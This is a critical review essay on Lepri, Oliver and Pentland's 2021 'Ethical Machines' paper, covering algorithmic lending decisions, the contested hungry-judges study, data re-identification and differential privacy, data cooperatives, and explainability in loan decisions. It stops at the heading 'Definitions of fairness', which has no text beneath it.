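# "Ethical Machines: The Human-centric Use of Artificial Intelligence" by Bruno Lepri, Nuria Oliver and Alex Pentland (2021)

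## What the paper argues and what it assumes

*Ethical Machines* is a perspective article that Bruno Lepri, Nuria Oliver and Alex Pentland published in the journal *iScience* in March 2021. It is about algorithmic decision-making, in which a model trained on data makes a decision about someone or helps a person make it. Banks use such models to decide on loans, employers to pick candidates, and courts to estimate whether a convicted person will offend again. The authors want to keep these systems, provided they serve the people they affect.

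Lepri, Oliver and Pentland have built some of the kinds of tools they write about. In 2021 Lepri worked at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, where he studied human behaviour through mobile phone data. Oliver worked at the Alicante unit of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning laboratories, and had earlier helped to design a credit score based on phone data. Pentland worked at the MIT Media Lab and had helped to develop software that lets people store and control their own data. All three belonged to Data-Pop Alliance, a group that promotes the use of data for development, and had co-written a 2015 study that classified crime hotspots from aggregated phone records.

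The article is a review that argues a thesis, and it contains no new experiment. Much of it comes from two earlier papers by overlapping groups, *The Tyranny of Data?* by Lepri, Staiano and colleagues (2016) and *Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Algorithmic Decision-making Processes* by Lepri, Oliver and colleagues (2018).

Bank lending illustrates the risks of algorithmic decisions. A bank fits a model to past borrowers' income, debts and repayment records, then uses it to estimate the probability that a new applicant will repay. If the estimate is 72% and the bank's cut-off is 75%, the bank refuses the loan, either automatically or through a loan officer who looks at the score. The bank may have fed the model phone or shopping data that the applicant never meant a lender to see, and perhaps nobody can tell the applicant what decided the result. The bank may even refuse an applicant because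 of how strangers behaved. In 2018 Lepri and colleagues cited credit card companies that had cut a customer's limit because other people who used the same shops had repaid badly.

Laid out as premises, the argument of 2021 runs like this:

1. People who decide about other people are biased, and they tire.
2. Algorithms can decide more objectively.
3. Algorithms also bring privacy violations, opacity and discrimination.
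4. Known techniques can reduce all of these.
5. **So** society can keep the benefits if it meets three requirements: privacy with personal ownership of data, transparency with accountability, and fairness.

The authors document premise 3 at length, and few people would dispute it. Premise 4 is a technical question with a different answer for each technique. The authors give premise 2 much less attention, although the motive for the whole project depends on it. If algorithms decide no better than people, the simplest way to avoid the three risks is not to use algorithms.

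### Are algorithms more objective?

In their summary, Lepri and colleagues say only that algorithms "might lead to more objective decisions", but a few pages later they list "advantages that can hardly be denied": algorithms are fast, they process more data than a person can, they don't get tired, hungry or bored, and nobody can bribe them. Most of this is true but beside the point, because a model that never tires can still make the same mistake every time.

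*Ethical Machines* supports its remark about hunger by citing a 2011 study of Israeli parole judges by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. According to Chatziathanasiou's *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (2022), eight judges made 1,112 decisions on fifty days over ten months, and two food breaks split each day into three sessions. Prisoners won about 65% of their requests at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues attributed this to fatigue.

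That inference depends on the cases being heard in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that the order was not random. The panel tries to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and within a session prisoners without a lawyer usually go last. Those prisoners win about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained when they controlled for legal representation, but, as Chatziathanasiou points out, they did not report whether it shrank.

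Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge unaffected by hunger. In the original data, favourable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21. The simulated judge glances at the next file, estimates how long the case will take, and calls the break early if it would overrun. With five minutes left, 12% of favourable cases and 46% of unfavourable ones would still fit into the session. Favourable cases make up 36% of the total, but only about 13% of those that fit. The simulated share of favourable rulings therefore falls over the session much as the real one does.

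The simulation produces the slope only if the judge has some foresight or the analyst discards the last 5% of each session's cases, as Danziger and colleagues did. It also doesn't rule out that hunger played some part. But the reported effect is extremely large for psychology. Glöckner converts it to a standardised difference of 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for "large", while a replication of mental depletion across 23 laboratories found 0.04. In Nautilus, the psychologist Daniel Lakens called the finding impossible and told colleagues to stop citing it.

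Lepri, Oliver and Pentland could have known both the 2011 reply by Weinshall-Margel and Shapard and Glöckner's 2016 paper. The abstract of the 2018 paper lists hunger among the things that sway human deciders. The 2021 abstract does not, but the body of the article still does. Chatziathanasiou objects to exactly this use of the study, because if judges jail people because they are hungry, almost any software looks like an improvement, and its biases get less scrutiny than they should.

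Premise 1 doesn't depend on the hungry judges study. A 2022 review, *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*, covers research on how judges might anchor on irrelevant figures when sentencing or fail to ignore inadmissible evidence. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (2020) compared 45 criminal judges and 60 criminal attorneys with 64 other people. The legal professionals shared some of the usual biases, but gruesome language and their own physiological arousal swayed them less. So human decision-makers are biased, though probably less than the hungry judges study suggests, and the amount varies by task.

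Premise 2 is a comparison, so it would not follow even if premise 1 were well supported. To their credit, Lepri and colleagues report evidence against their own position on this point. In a mass collaboration whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 teams used machine learning and data from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study to predict life outcomes, including a child's school grades, a child's grit and whether the household would face eviction. The best predictions were not very accurate and were only slightly better than those of simple baseline models.

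Salganik and colleagues concluded that before policymakers use such a model, they should ask whether it is accurate enough for the setting and whether it clearly beats simple statistics or human experts. Lepri and colleagues repeat this advice but never apply it to the decisions about loans, jobs and criminal sentences that open their article. The result does not refute premise 2, because loan repayment may well be easier to predict than a child's grades, and the 160 teams did not compete against human judges. But it does shift the burden of proof to those who defend the premise, and the case for accepting an opaque model is weak where a simple one does nearly as well.

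The second piece of contrary evidence is that people sometimes perceive algorithmic decisions as less fair than human ones. In a 2018 online experiment, Min Kyung Lee had participants read about a managerial decision attributed to either a person or an algorithm. They rated the two as equally fair and trustworthy for "mechanical" tasks, such as processing large amounts of data, but rated the algorithm lower on both counts for tasks that call for "human" skills, such as subjective judgement. In two laboratory studies in 2017, Lee and Baykal had similarly found that people who had to divide limited resources judged an algorithm's division, which took no account of altruism, less fair than one the group had talked through.

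These studies measure what people think of a decision, which may have little to do with how good it is, and the participants read only a short description and have no stake in the outcome. But hiring, one of the article's leading examples, plausibly belongs with the "human" tasks. Candidates could find even a more accurate hiring model unfair, and that objection is hard to dismiss in a programme presented as human-centric.

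### What "human-centric" means

Lepri and colleagues define human-centric AI as "a social and technological framework that enhances the abilities of individuals" and that "serves the objectives of human development". They want systems that preserve autonomy, complement people's intelligence, operate transparently and make society fairer. They say they are not trying to make algorithms more trustworthy so that more organisations adopt them.

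This goes well beyond the three requirements. A bank could guard its applicants' data, explain every refusal and approve each group at the same rate without enhancing anybody's abilities. The mismatch is common in the field. *What is critical for human-centered AI at work?* (2023) draws on a literature review by Wilkens and colleagues, who found five meanings of the term, including a protection-oriented and a potential-oriented one. *Ethical Machines* uses the potential-oriented meaning in its definition, though its requirements are nearly all about protection.

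Ryan (2024), in *We're only human after all*, criticises the concept of human-centred AI itself. He selected twenty texts on the subject and read them against the philosopher Michel Foucault's history of the idea of "man". He quotes *Ethical Machines*, which argues that humans belong at the centre because they are both "the actors and the subjects" of algorithmic decisions. Ryan answers that this fact does not by itself justify putting them there, and that the phrase "human-centred" has no real opponent, since no developer claims to be machine-centred. Companies can therefore easily endorse the slogan without changing anything, which Ryan calls "human-washing".

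The charge applies more to the slogan than to the article. An outsider can check whether a lender approves two groups at the same rate, or whether it gives refused applicants a reason, and a lender can fail such a check. The authors set no thresholds, however, so they leave open what counts as a failure. Ryan also finds it inconsistent to blame algorithmic bias on humans and then prescribe more human control. That objection seems hasty, because the auditor who compares approval rates is a different person, with a different job, from the loan officer whose prejudices shaped the data.

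Another of Ryan's objections is harder to answer. He thinks much of the harm comes from sorting people into categories at all, so supervising the sorting better wouldn't remove that harm. Group fairness measures have the same problem, because comparing approval rates between groups requires assigning people to groups first. A defender can reply that every selective lender sorts applicants somehow, with or without a computer. That still leaves the question of whether a given decision should involve scoring people at all, which Lepri and colleagues mention only briefly.

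Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that all AI is already human-centred and so the label distinguishes nothing. Guest defines AI as any relationship in which an artefact appears to take over some human cognitive labour, and thinks the useful question is what happens to the human. The relationship can enhance a skill (as an abacus does for mental arithmetic), replace the labour harmlessly, or displace people and leave them less skilled. A pocket calculator, for example, does an adult no harm but keeps a child from learning to add. Guest also insists on counting hidden workers, such as those who refine a chatbot's output for low pay.

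A defender of the 2021 article can accept most of this, since "enhances the abilities of individuals" is already close to Guest's test and the calculator example supports judging each use of a system separately. But Guest exposes a gap in which people the article considers. The human in *Ethical Machines* is nearly always the person the decision is about. The article hardly mentions the loan officer who loses the skill of judging an applicant, or the people who prepare the data.

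### What changed between 2016 and 2021

In their 2016 chapter, Lepri and colleagues also set three requirements: personal ownership of data, transparency with accountability, and "living labs", communities of volunteers who try out new ways of doing things in their ordinary lives. They listed discrimination as a risk but set no separate requirement for it. In the 2021 paper, fairness replaces living labs as the third requirement.

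"Ethical Machines" describes the Mobile Territorial Lab, which the Fondazione Bruno Kessler launched with Telecom Italia, Telefonica and the MIT Media Lab. Researchers there followed more than 100 families for over three years through smartphones and questionnaires. Participants kept their data in a personal store and could choose to share it in anonymised form, for example to compare household spending with other young families. The researchers also asked them what price they would put on their own data. A second lab, on mobility and safety, opened in Bogotá in May 2016.

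"Ethical Machines" also drops the Open Algorithms project (OPAL), which has a whole section in the 2018 paper. OPAL's partners included Data-Pop Alliance, the MIT Media Lab and the telecom company Orange, and its principle was to send the code to the data. Someone who wants a poverty map, for example, submits an algorithm, which experts, officials or representatives of the affected communities vet and digitally sign. The phone company then runs it and returns only the result, which it may filter first, so the raw call records stay on the company's own servers.

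In 2018 Lepri and colleagues reported OPAL pilots in Senegal and Colombia, supported by both countries' national statistical offices, and hoped to add two more countries by the end of that year. They acknowledged that OPAL does nothing about how a company uses its data internally and cannot by itself correct bias in the data.

The 2021 article mentions neither OPAL nor the living labs, and doesn't explain why. It instead describes the data cooperative, a member-owned body that manages its members' personal data. Fairness surely deserved its more prominent place, but the living lab was the only requirement that made anyone try a system out with real people, and nothing in the new list does that.

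### The agenda

Lepri and colleagues spread their proposals for research and policy throughout the text. They most often call for mixed teams from machine learning, human-computer interaction, psychology, decision theory, philosophy and law, which would collaborate through joint publications, conferences, projects and institutions. They do not say who would pay for these teams or who would decide when the engineer and the lawyer disagree. The abstract and introduction include citizens in the teams, but the conclusion omits them from its list.

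These teams are to test systems, particularly competing measures of fairness, "in the real-world". The article gives no site, duration or criterion for success, whereas the 2016 chapter described families, partners and a city.

The authors want to teach policymakers, journalists and activists computational thinking and the basics of AI. They also want people affected by a decision to be able to turn to independent technical experts. The second idea may be more useful, because someone who has been refused a loan needs help too soon to take a course first. It would also need funding, and the authors don't propose how to provide it.

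The last item is legislation in favour of open-source systems, as a remedy for companies that deliberately keep their algorithms secret. Lepri and colleagues concede that such laws would often conflict with business interests, and that anti-fraud and anti-spam systems have to stay opaque to work. A workable law would therefore need exemptions, but they suggest none. Their wording has also softened since 2016 and 2018, when they wrote of legislation that would "force decision-makers towards the use of open source systems", whereas in 2021 they propose only that the law favour such systems.

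## Privacy and ownership of personal data

Lepri and colleagues discuss two dangers under one heading, "computational violations of privacy". One is that an attacker may pick out a person's record from a dataset that contains no names, and the other is that a company may work out facts about a person that no dataset contains. The difference matters for premise 4, the claim that known techniques can reduce the risks, because most of the techniques in the article address only the first danger.

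### Re-identification

In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of location records for 1.5 million phone users. The records gave each user's position every hour, as precisely as the phone company's antennas allowed. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the users. Blurring the data helps little. Uniqueness falls only as the 1/10 power of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would still be about four-fifths as unique.

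Pentland co-wrote a sequel about card payments, *Unique in the shopping mall*, with de Montjoye, Radaelli and Singh (2015). They analysed three months of purchases by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops, without names or account numbers. Suppose an attacker knows that Scott went to a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant on 24 September. If only one customer in the data did both, that customer is Scott, and the attacker can see all his other purchases. Knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of customers. The researchers then made the data less precise by grouping the shops into clusters of 350, the dates into 15-day windows and the prices into broad bands. Four purchases then singled out fewer than 15% of customers, but ten still singled out more than 80%.

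These percentages are the share of people whose trace an attacker could single out by already knowing several facts about them. They don't mean that a stranger could identify the people in 90% of the records. But many attackers do know a few facts. For example, a bank that has seen some of an applicant's card payments could find the same person in an "anonymous" dataset it has bought, and read the rest of that person's records.

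People cannot count on a larger dataset to keep them anonymous either. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* puts the risk at 22% or more, compared with the 5% that a United Nations data centre accepts. It also cites European guidance with three separate tests of anonymity: whether someone can single a person out, link that person's records, or infer something new about them.

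### Inference

The standard example of the third of these, inference, is a study of Facebook Likes by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They compressed the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers into at most 100 summary variables and fitted simple regressions to predict what the volunteers had disclosed elsewhere. They reported an accuracy of 95% for distinguishing African Americans from Caucasian Americans, 88% for gay from heterosexual men, and 85% for Democrats from Republicans.

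Lepri and colleagues repeat these figures as the share of "cases" the model gets right, which is easy to misread. Each figure is the chance of correctly telling apart two people, one from each group. A company would have to classify people one at a time, and only 4.3% of the men in the sample were labelled gay. A score of 88% is compatible with a cut-off that catches 80% of gay men and wrongly flags 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 men, it would flag about 34 who are gay and 191 who are not, so roughly 85% of the men flagged would not be gay.

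Kosinski and colleagues point out that even an incorrect prediction could endanger someone. Avoiding explicitly gay pages also offers little protection. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked such a page, so the model had to rely on popular pages such as Britney Spears's.

Personality is harder to infer. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis with correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between predicted and measured traits, so digital traces account for at most 16% of the variation. Lepri and colleagues link such predictions to Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used millions of Facebook profiles without consent for political advertising. Correlations this size give some reason to doubt how well anyone could target individuals by personality.

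### Differential privacy

Of the remedies in *Ethical Machines*, differential privacy has the most precise definition. A computation M satisfies it if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible results and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. M has to involve some randomness. The number ε, the "privacy budget", limits how far one record can shift the odds of any result. At ε = 0 the result doesn't depend on the data at all, which is perfectly private and perfectly useless.

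Randomised response, an old survey technique, shows how this works. A researcher asks people whether they have ever defaulted on a loan. Each person secretly flips a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails flips again to choose between "yes" and "no". Someone who has defaulted says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who hasn't says it with probability 1/4. The larger probability is three times the smaller, and the same holds for "no", so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

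The researcher can still estimate the overall rate. If a share p of people have defaulted, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 35% "yes" implies that 20% have defaulted. But at that default rate, the survey needs nearly six times as many people to be as accurate as one with honest answers.

Differential privacy limits how much difference one person's participation makes. Lepri and colleagues describe this correctly in their sentence about leaving out one data point, but just before it they write that differential privacy "can quantify the probability of a privacy leak with guarantees". This is wrong, at least in the ordinary sense of those words, because ε bounds a ratio, and what an observer concludes also depends on what the observer believed before. With the coins above, a "yes" raises a suspicion of 1% to about 3%, one of 20% to 43%, and one of 90% to 96%, so no single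 probability of a leak covers all three cases.

The mistake matters in practice because companies sell the technique. NIST, the American standards agency, gives the example of a vendor that promises its software makes re-identification impossible. In 2025, NIST issued guidelines for evaluating such claims.

### Federated learning and encrypted computation

Federated learning trains one shared model while the raw data stays where it is. Suppose five banks want a joint model of loan default:

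1. A central server sends every bank the current model.
2. Each bank improves the model on its own customers' records.
3. Each bank sends back only the changed parameters, the numbers inside the model.
4. The server combines the changes, and the cycle repeats.

The server and the other banks never receive a customer's record. OPAL, a project that Lepri and colleagues dropped from the 2021 article, also sent code to the data. But the parameters can carry traces of the records. The authors concede that a model may memorise some characteristics of the raw data, which an attacker could extract. They suggest adding differential privacy to hide each participant's contribution. If the participants are banks, however, this means hiding a whole bank's contribution, which is harder than hiding one customer's.

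Encrypted computation lets one party run calculations on data it cannot read. With homomorphic encryption, for example, a loan applicant encrypts their income and debts, the bank runs its model on the encrypted figures, and the applicant decrypts the score without seeing the model.

Secure multi-party computation protects private data by splitting it into pieces held by different parties. For example, three banks might want to know a borrower's total debt without telling each other what they have lent. A bank that is owed €40,000 splits that figure into random amounts that add up to it, such as €13,000, €90,000 and −€63,000, then keeps one and gives one to each of the other banks. All three banks do this, add up the amounts they hold, and announce their subtotals. The subtotals add up to the borrower's total debt, and no bank has seen another's figure.

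However, someone still has to see the decrypted score. If only the applicant can decrypt it, the bank can't use it to decide on the loan, and if the bank sees it, the bank learns whatever it reveals about the applicant.

### The cost for large models

Noise does little damage to an average over many people, but much more damage to a large language model, because the model has to learn many facts that only a few documents mention.

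*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters that a Google team trained under differential privacy from the start. At each training step, the software caps how much any one example can change the model, then adds random noise. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2, with an extra allowance (δ) of about one in ten billion. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for a similar model without the guarantee and 6.0 for the much older GPT-2. The team judges the model to be about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

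The team gave the model the openings of roughly a million training passages and did not detect it reproducing any of the continuations. Earlier Gemma models without the guarantee all did so to some degree.

Even this guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) rather than a person. If someone's details appear in k sequences, the factor e^ε grows to about e^(kε). The training mix could include a document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. At seven copies the factor would be e^14, more than a million, and the guarantee would offer very little protection.

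In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured a different drawback of differential privacy. They trained an existing model further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, had it write articles, and checked the claims in them. On AI topics, 37.7% of claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Before this training, the model scored 32.9%, so at ε = 8 it seems to have learned nothing about these topics. It also made up false facts in place of the ones it had failed to learn. Even ε = 8 is a weak privacy guarantee, since it lets one training sequence change the odds of a result by a factor of nearly 3,000.

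A bank's credit model has far fewer facts to memorise than a language model, so differential privacy would probably reduce its accuracy less. Lost accuracy may therefore not be the main objection to using differential privacy in loan decisions.

### Harm from other people's data

The bigger problem is that differential privacy permits inference by design. Dwork (2011), one of the inventors of the definition, illustrates this with a parable. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, go up. They go up whether or not Mary took part in the study. The finding harms her, and her participation doesn't. (It also helps her, because she decides to quit.)

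Suppose a company trains the Likes model with full differential privacy. Leaving out any one volunteer would hardly change the model, so it works about equally well on people who never volunteered, and the company needs only their Likes to use it. Federated learning and encryption during training also protect the volunteers' records, but they still leave the company with a model it can use this way. None of these tools would help the credit card customer whose limit fell because strangers who used the same shops had repaid badly.

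Lepri and colleagues mention one technique for preventing inference, adversarial training, which alters data so that an attacker can't recover sensitive traits from it. But this depends on whoever releases the data wanting to remove those traits. A lender who profits from using them has no reason to, so someone else has to control what the lender may see and use.

### Data cooperatives

To give people control of their data, Lepri and colleagues propose the data cooperative, an idea from Hardjono and Pentland's *Data Cooperatives* (2019). Members legally own their data and keep it in a personal data store, where they can add or delete records and suspend access. The store may be on a member's own server or at the cooperative, which then handles encryption and upkeep. The cooperative analyses its members' data for their benefit and uses what it learns to negotiate better services and discounts.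 It owes them a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put their interests first. Lepri and colleagues take this to mean that the members own and control the organisation, but a lawyer owes clients a similar duty without being owned by them. A cooperative needs both the duty and member ownership and control, because without the duty a majority of members could vote to sell everyone's data cheaply.

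The model is the credit union, a bank that its customers own. In Walsh's article *How credit unions could help people make the most of personal data*, Pentland says that "ownership isn't enough", because individuals have little bargaining power. A lender can more easily turn away one applicant who won't share phone records than 100,000 members who all refuse, and it may even treat a single applicant's refusal as a bad sign.

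This gives the cooperative some control over inference, which the cryptographic tools lack. It can't stop a lender from training a model on non-members' data, and Kosinski's study suggests that tens of thousands of volunteers are enough. But the lender also needs the applicant's own data to make a prediction, and the cooperative can withhold that.

Lepri and colleagues also cite an argument from justice by Loi and colleagues (2020). The philosopher John Rawls favoured a "property-owning democracy", which spreads productive assets widely from the start instead of only redistributing income afterwards. Loi and colleagues count personal data among those assets. They argue that a society with many data cooperatives would come closer to Rawls's fair equality of opportunity, because people would have equal access to the data they need to develop their talents.

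The argument is more convincing for some kinds of data than for others. A driver who can take years of good ratings to a new employer has gained an opportunity, but it's hard to see what talent a share in pooled shopping records would help someone develop. Cooperatives would also have a reason to recruit wealthy members, whose data buyers probably value more, which would work against equality.

### European law and Pentland's later proposals

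The EU's 2022 Data Governance Act gave data cooperatives a legal framework, treating them as one kind of "data intermediation service". Providers must notify the authorities and keep intermediation legally separate from other services they sell. This separation may be difficult for a cooperative that is also supposed to analyse data and negotiate discounts.

The evidence on how the sector has fared is discouraging, although it concerns intermediaries in general. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus*, a draft law of May 2026, still calls this an "emerging market" and concludes that the rules are too strict for providers to find a sustainable financial model. It would repeal the Act and move a lighter version of the Act's rules into another law. Registration would become voluntary, a looser "functional" separation would replace the legal one, and governments could subsidise providers. Only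 registered providers could use the official label, as Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains.

EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objects in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that the trust regime risks becoming nominal. It has a point, because an intermediary with something to hide could choose not to register. But compulsory rules protect nobody if they leave every cooperative unable to pay its staff. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks with the Parliament were still to come. In mid-November the reform was still a proposal, so the 2022 regime applies for now.

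Pentland has since assigned the duty of loyalty to software instead of an organisation. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Power of Choice* (2025) reports a talk in which he proposed "loyal agents", AI systems that serve the individual and prompt reflection instead of telling people what to do. A note to his essay *Big Changes in the World* (2026) similarly recommends his book *Shared Wisdom* to readers who want AI to strengthen human insight.

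An agent like this could read a lender's terms for its user and refuse to share the user's phone records. But it has to know a great deal about someone to serve them well, so anyone with access to its memory could infer an unusual amount about them. The duty of loyalty would therefore have to bind the company that runs the agent. An agent that negotiates for one person also has no more bargaining power than that person, unless many agents act together, as the members of a cooperative do.

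## Transparency, accountability and fairness

People who control their own data may still not know why a bank refused them a loan or who at the bank is responsible for the decision. Lepri and colleagues address both problems with one requirement, but a bank can solve either without the other. They define accountability as clarity about who is responsible for a decision that an algorithm makes or supports. Lepri and colleagues (2018) describe transparency as openness about the data and how the model works.

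A bank can be transparent without being accountable. If its cut-off is 75% and it refuses an applicant whose estimated chance of repaying is 72%, it might publish its model while the loan officer and the software supplier blame each other for the refusal. It would be accountable but still lack transparency if the head of credit signed every refusal and heard every appeal but the formula stayed secret. The 2018 definition of accountability was more demanding because it required someone to accept responsibility, whereas a bank can make it clear which manager is responsible without that manager ever correcting anything.

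### Accountability without disclosure

To show that accountability doesn't always need transparency, Lepri and colleagues cite a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, *Accountable Algorithms*. The method is cryptographic, and at the bank it would work roughly like this:

1. Before it takes any applications, the bank publishes a commitment to its model. This is a string of characters that works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the model from it, and the bank can't swap in another model later.
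2. For each applicant, the bank commits in the same way to the data it used, and records the decision.
3. The bank publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model gives that decision on that data, and reveals nothing else.

The method produces an audit log whose integrity anyone can verify, according to a talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*. The bank could no longer invent a stricter rule for an applicant it dislikes. In a blog summary, *accountable algorithms* (2016), the researchers also suggest that policymakers think in terms of "invariants", facts about a system that hold for every input. One invariant might be that changing an applicant's recorded race never changes the decision.

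Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, argues that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes rather than in the code. This seems right, because a bank can prove that it applied the same rule to everybody, yet that rule may still penalise everyone from a poor neighbourhood.

### Three kinds of opacity

Lepri and colleagues adopt Jenna Burrell's (2016) distinction between intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity. All three could arise at a bank that uses an algorithm to score loan applicants. Opacity is intentional when the bank hides its formula from competitors, or from applicants who might game it. Lepri and colleagues propose open-source laws to address this. Opacity is illiterate when the bank publishes the formula but applicants can't understand it, and for this they propose education programmes and independent experts. Opacity is intrinsic when even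 the bank's own engineers may be unable to say why a large neural network gave an applicant a score of 72% rather than 76%. They suggest using a simpler model to characterise the complex one's decisions, though they concede that the simpler model is usually an imperfect copy.

None of these remedies can replace another. A law that forced the bank to publish its neural network would end the secrecy, but the applicant would be about as confused as before.

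### Audits and explanations

An auditor treats the model as a black box, submitting applications and recording the results. To test the effect of postcodes, the auditor could submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. If the bank approves 620 from one postcode and 540 from the other, the postcode affects its decisions. But the auditor still can't tell the applicant with 72% which factors decided that particular case.

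A global explanation describes a whole model, for example using a small decision tree trained to imitate it, and is hard to produce for a model with many parameters. A local explanation covers one decision. Many European discussions of a legal right to an explanation concern local explanations. Counterfactual explanations are probably the easiest to understand.

Suppose the refused applicant earns €30,000 and owes €12,000. For applicants like this one, the model adds one percentage point for every €1,000 less debt and half a point for every €1,000 more income. The applicant is three points short, so the bank can say, "We would have approved you if you had owed €3,000 less," or, "We would have approved you if you had earned €6,000 more."

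A counterfactual explanation is meant to report the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. The smallest change is to the debt if measured in euros, but to the income if measured as a percentage of the current figure, because the income would have to rise by 20% and the debt would have to fall by 25%. The bank chooses how to measure the change, so it can choose which explanation to give. If moving across the river would also have added three points, the bank has an obvious reason to mention the debt instead.

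Lepri and colleagues draw on Tim Miller's survey of research on human explanation. Miller found that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and want only one or a few causes. Counterfactuals suit both preferences. He also reports that people find causes more helpful than statistical associations. A counterfactual can mislead people about causes, because paying off €3,000 would change the applicant's score but might not improve their real chance of repaying.

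### Do interpretable models predict worse?

The bank could avoid much of this trouble by using a model simple enough for people to understand. Lepri and colleagues warn that such models "tend to be also less accurate", citing one 2016 paper, and present explanations added afterwards as a way to avoid the trade-off.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin finds that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, such as income and debts. For example, COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, needs more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is just as accurate. With 130 factors,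 if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin also objects that explanations added afterwards are unfaithful to the model. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, the bank could use it instead of the model. If it matches for only 90% of applicants, the other 10% get a wrong explanation, and nobody can tell which applicants they are.

Later evidence mostly supports Rudin on accuracy, at least for data in tables, such as a bank's records. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) compares an interpretable model with the opaque ones it is built on, across 55 datasets. The interpretable model averaged 82.87% accuracy, against 83.05% for a single opaque model and 83.33% for a combination of several, and the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the larger gap is real, the interpretable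 model would make only about 460 more wrong predictions in 100,000 loan applications.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, they found no stable ranking of the methods, so a bank would have to try several on its own records. They compared interpretable methods only with each other, but they cite an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

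Some evidence suggests that interpretability can reduce accuracy. The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) includes a study of sixteen pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate than interpretable ones, though the difference was limited. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network that beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. But that network was also designed to be interpretable, so the result counts more against old simple models than against interpretability.

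The word "interpretable" also covers very different levels of explanation. The 2026 kernel model shows how much weight each past case had in a prediction, but it measures similarity using 512 computed numbers that mean nothing to a reader. An applicant could learn which past borrowers counted against them without learning why the model treated them as similar. That explains much less than three rules about age and past crimes do.

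Rudin would forbid a black box in any decision that deeply affects people's lives unless the user can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, predicts that such a rule would rarely, if ever, allow a black box. For loans, requiring lenders to try simple models first and publish the difference in accuracy would probably do most of the same good and be easier to enforce.

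### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Lepri and colleagues want explanations partly so that people can tell when to object to a decision. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a similar idea with 306 people recruited online. Each participant judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Some saw only the advice, while others could also consult a dashboard of explanations, including counterfactuals, or ask a chatbot about them.

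When participants were right at first and the advice was wrong, they kept their correct answer 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and only 11% with a chatbot based on a large language model. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, because explanations also made participants somewhat more willing to accept good advice. He et al. suspect that the explanations gave participants an illusion of understanding.

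Other experiments are more encouraging, but they don't show people catching more of the AI's errors. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) ran a loan experiment with 288 people and found that counterfactual explanations raised accuracy and increased reliance on the AI when it was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, which is not a measurable difference.

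The participants in these studies were in the loan officer's position. A refused applicant has a stronger motive to look for mistakes and knows facts that the bank doesn't, for example, that the €12,000 debt belongs to someone with the same name. Explanations may therefore be more useful to the applicant than to the officer who is supposed to check the model.

### Definitions of fairness

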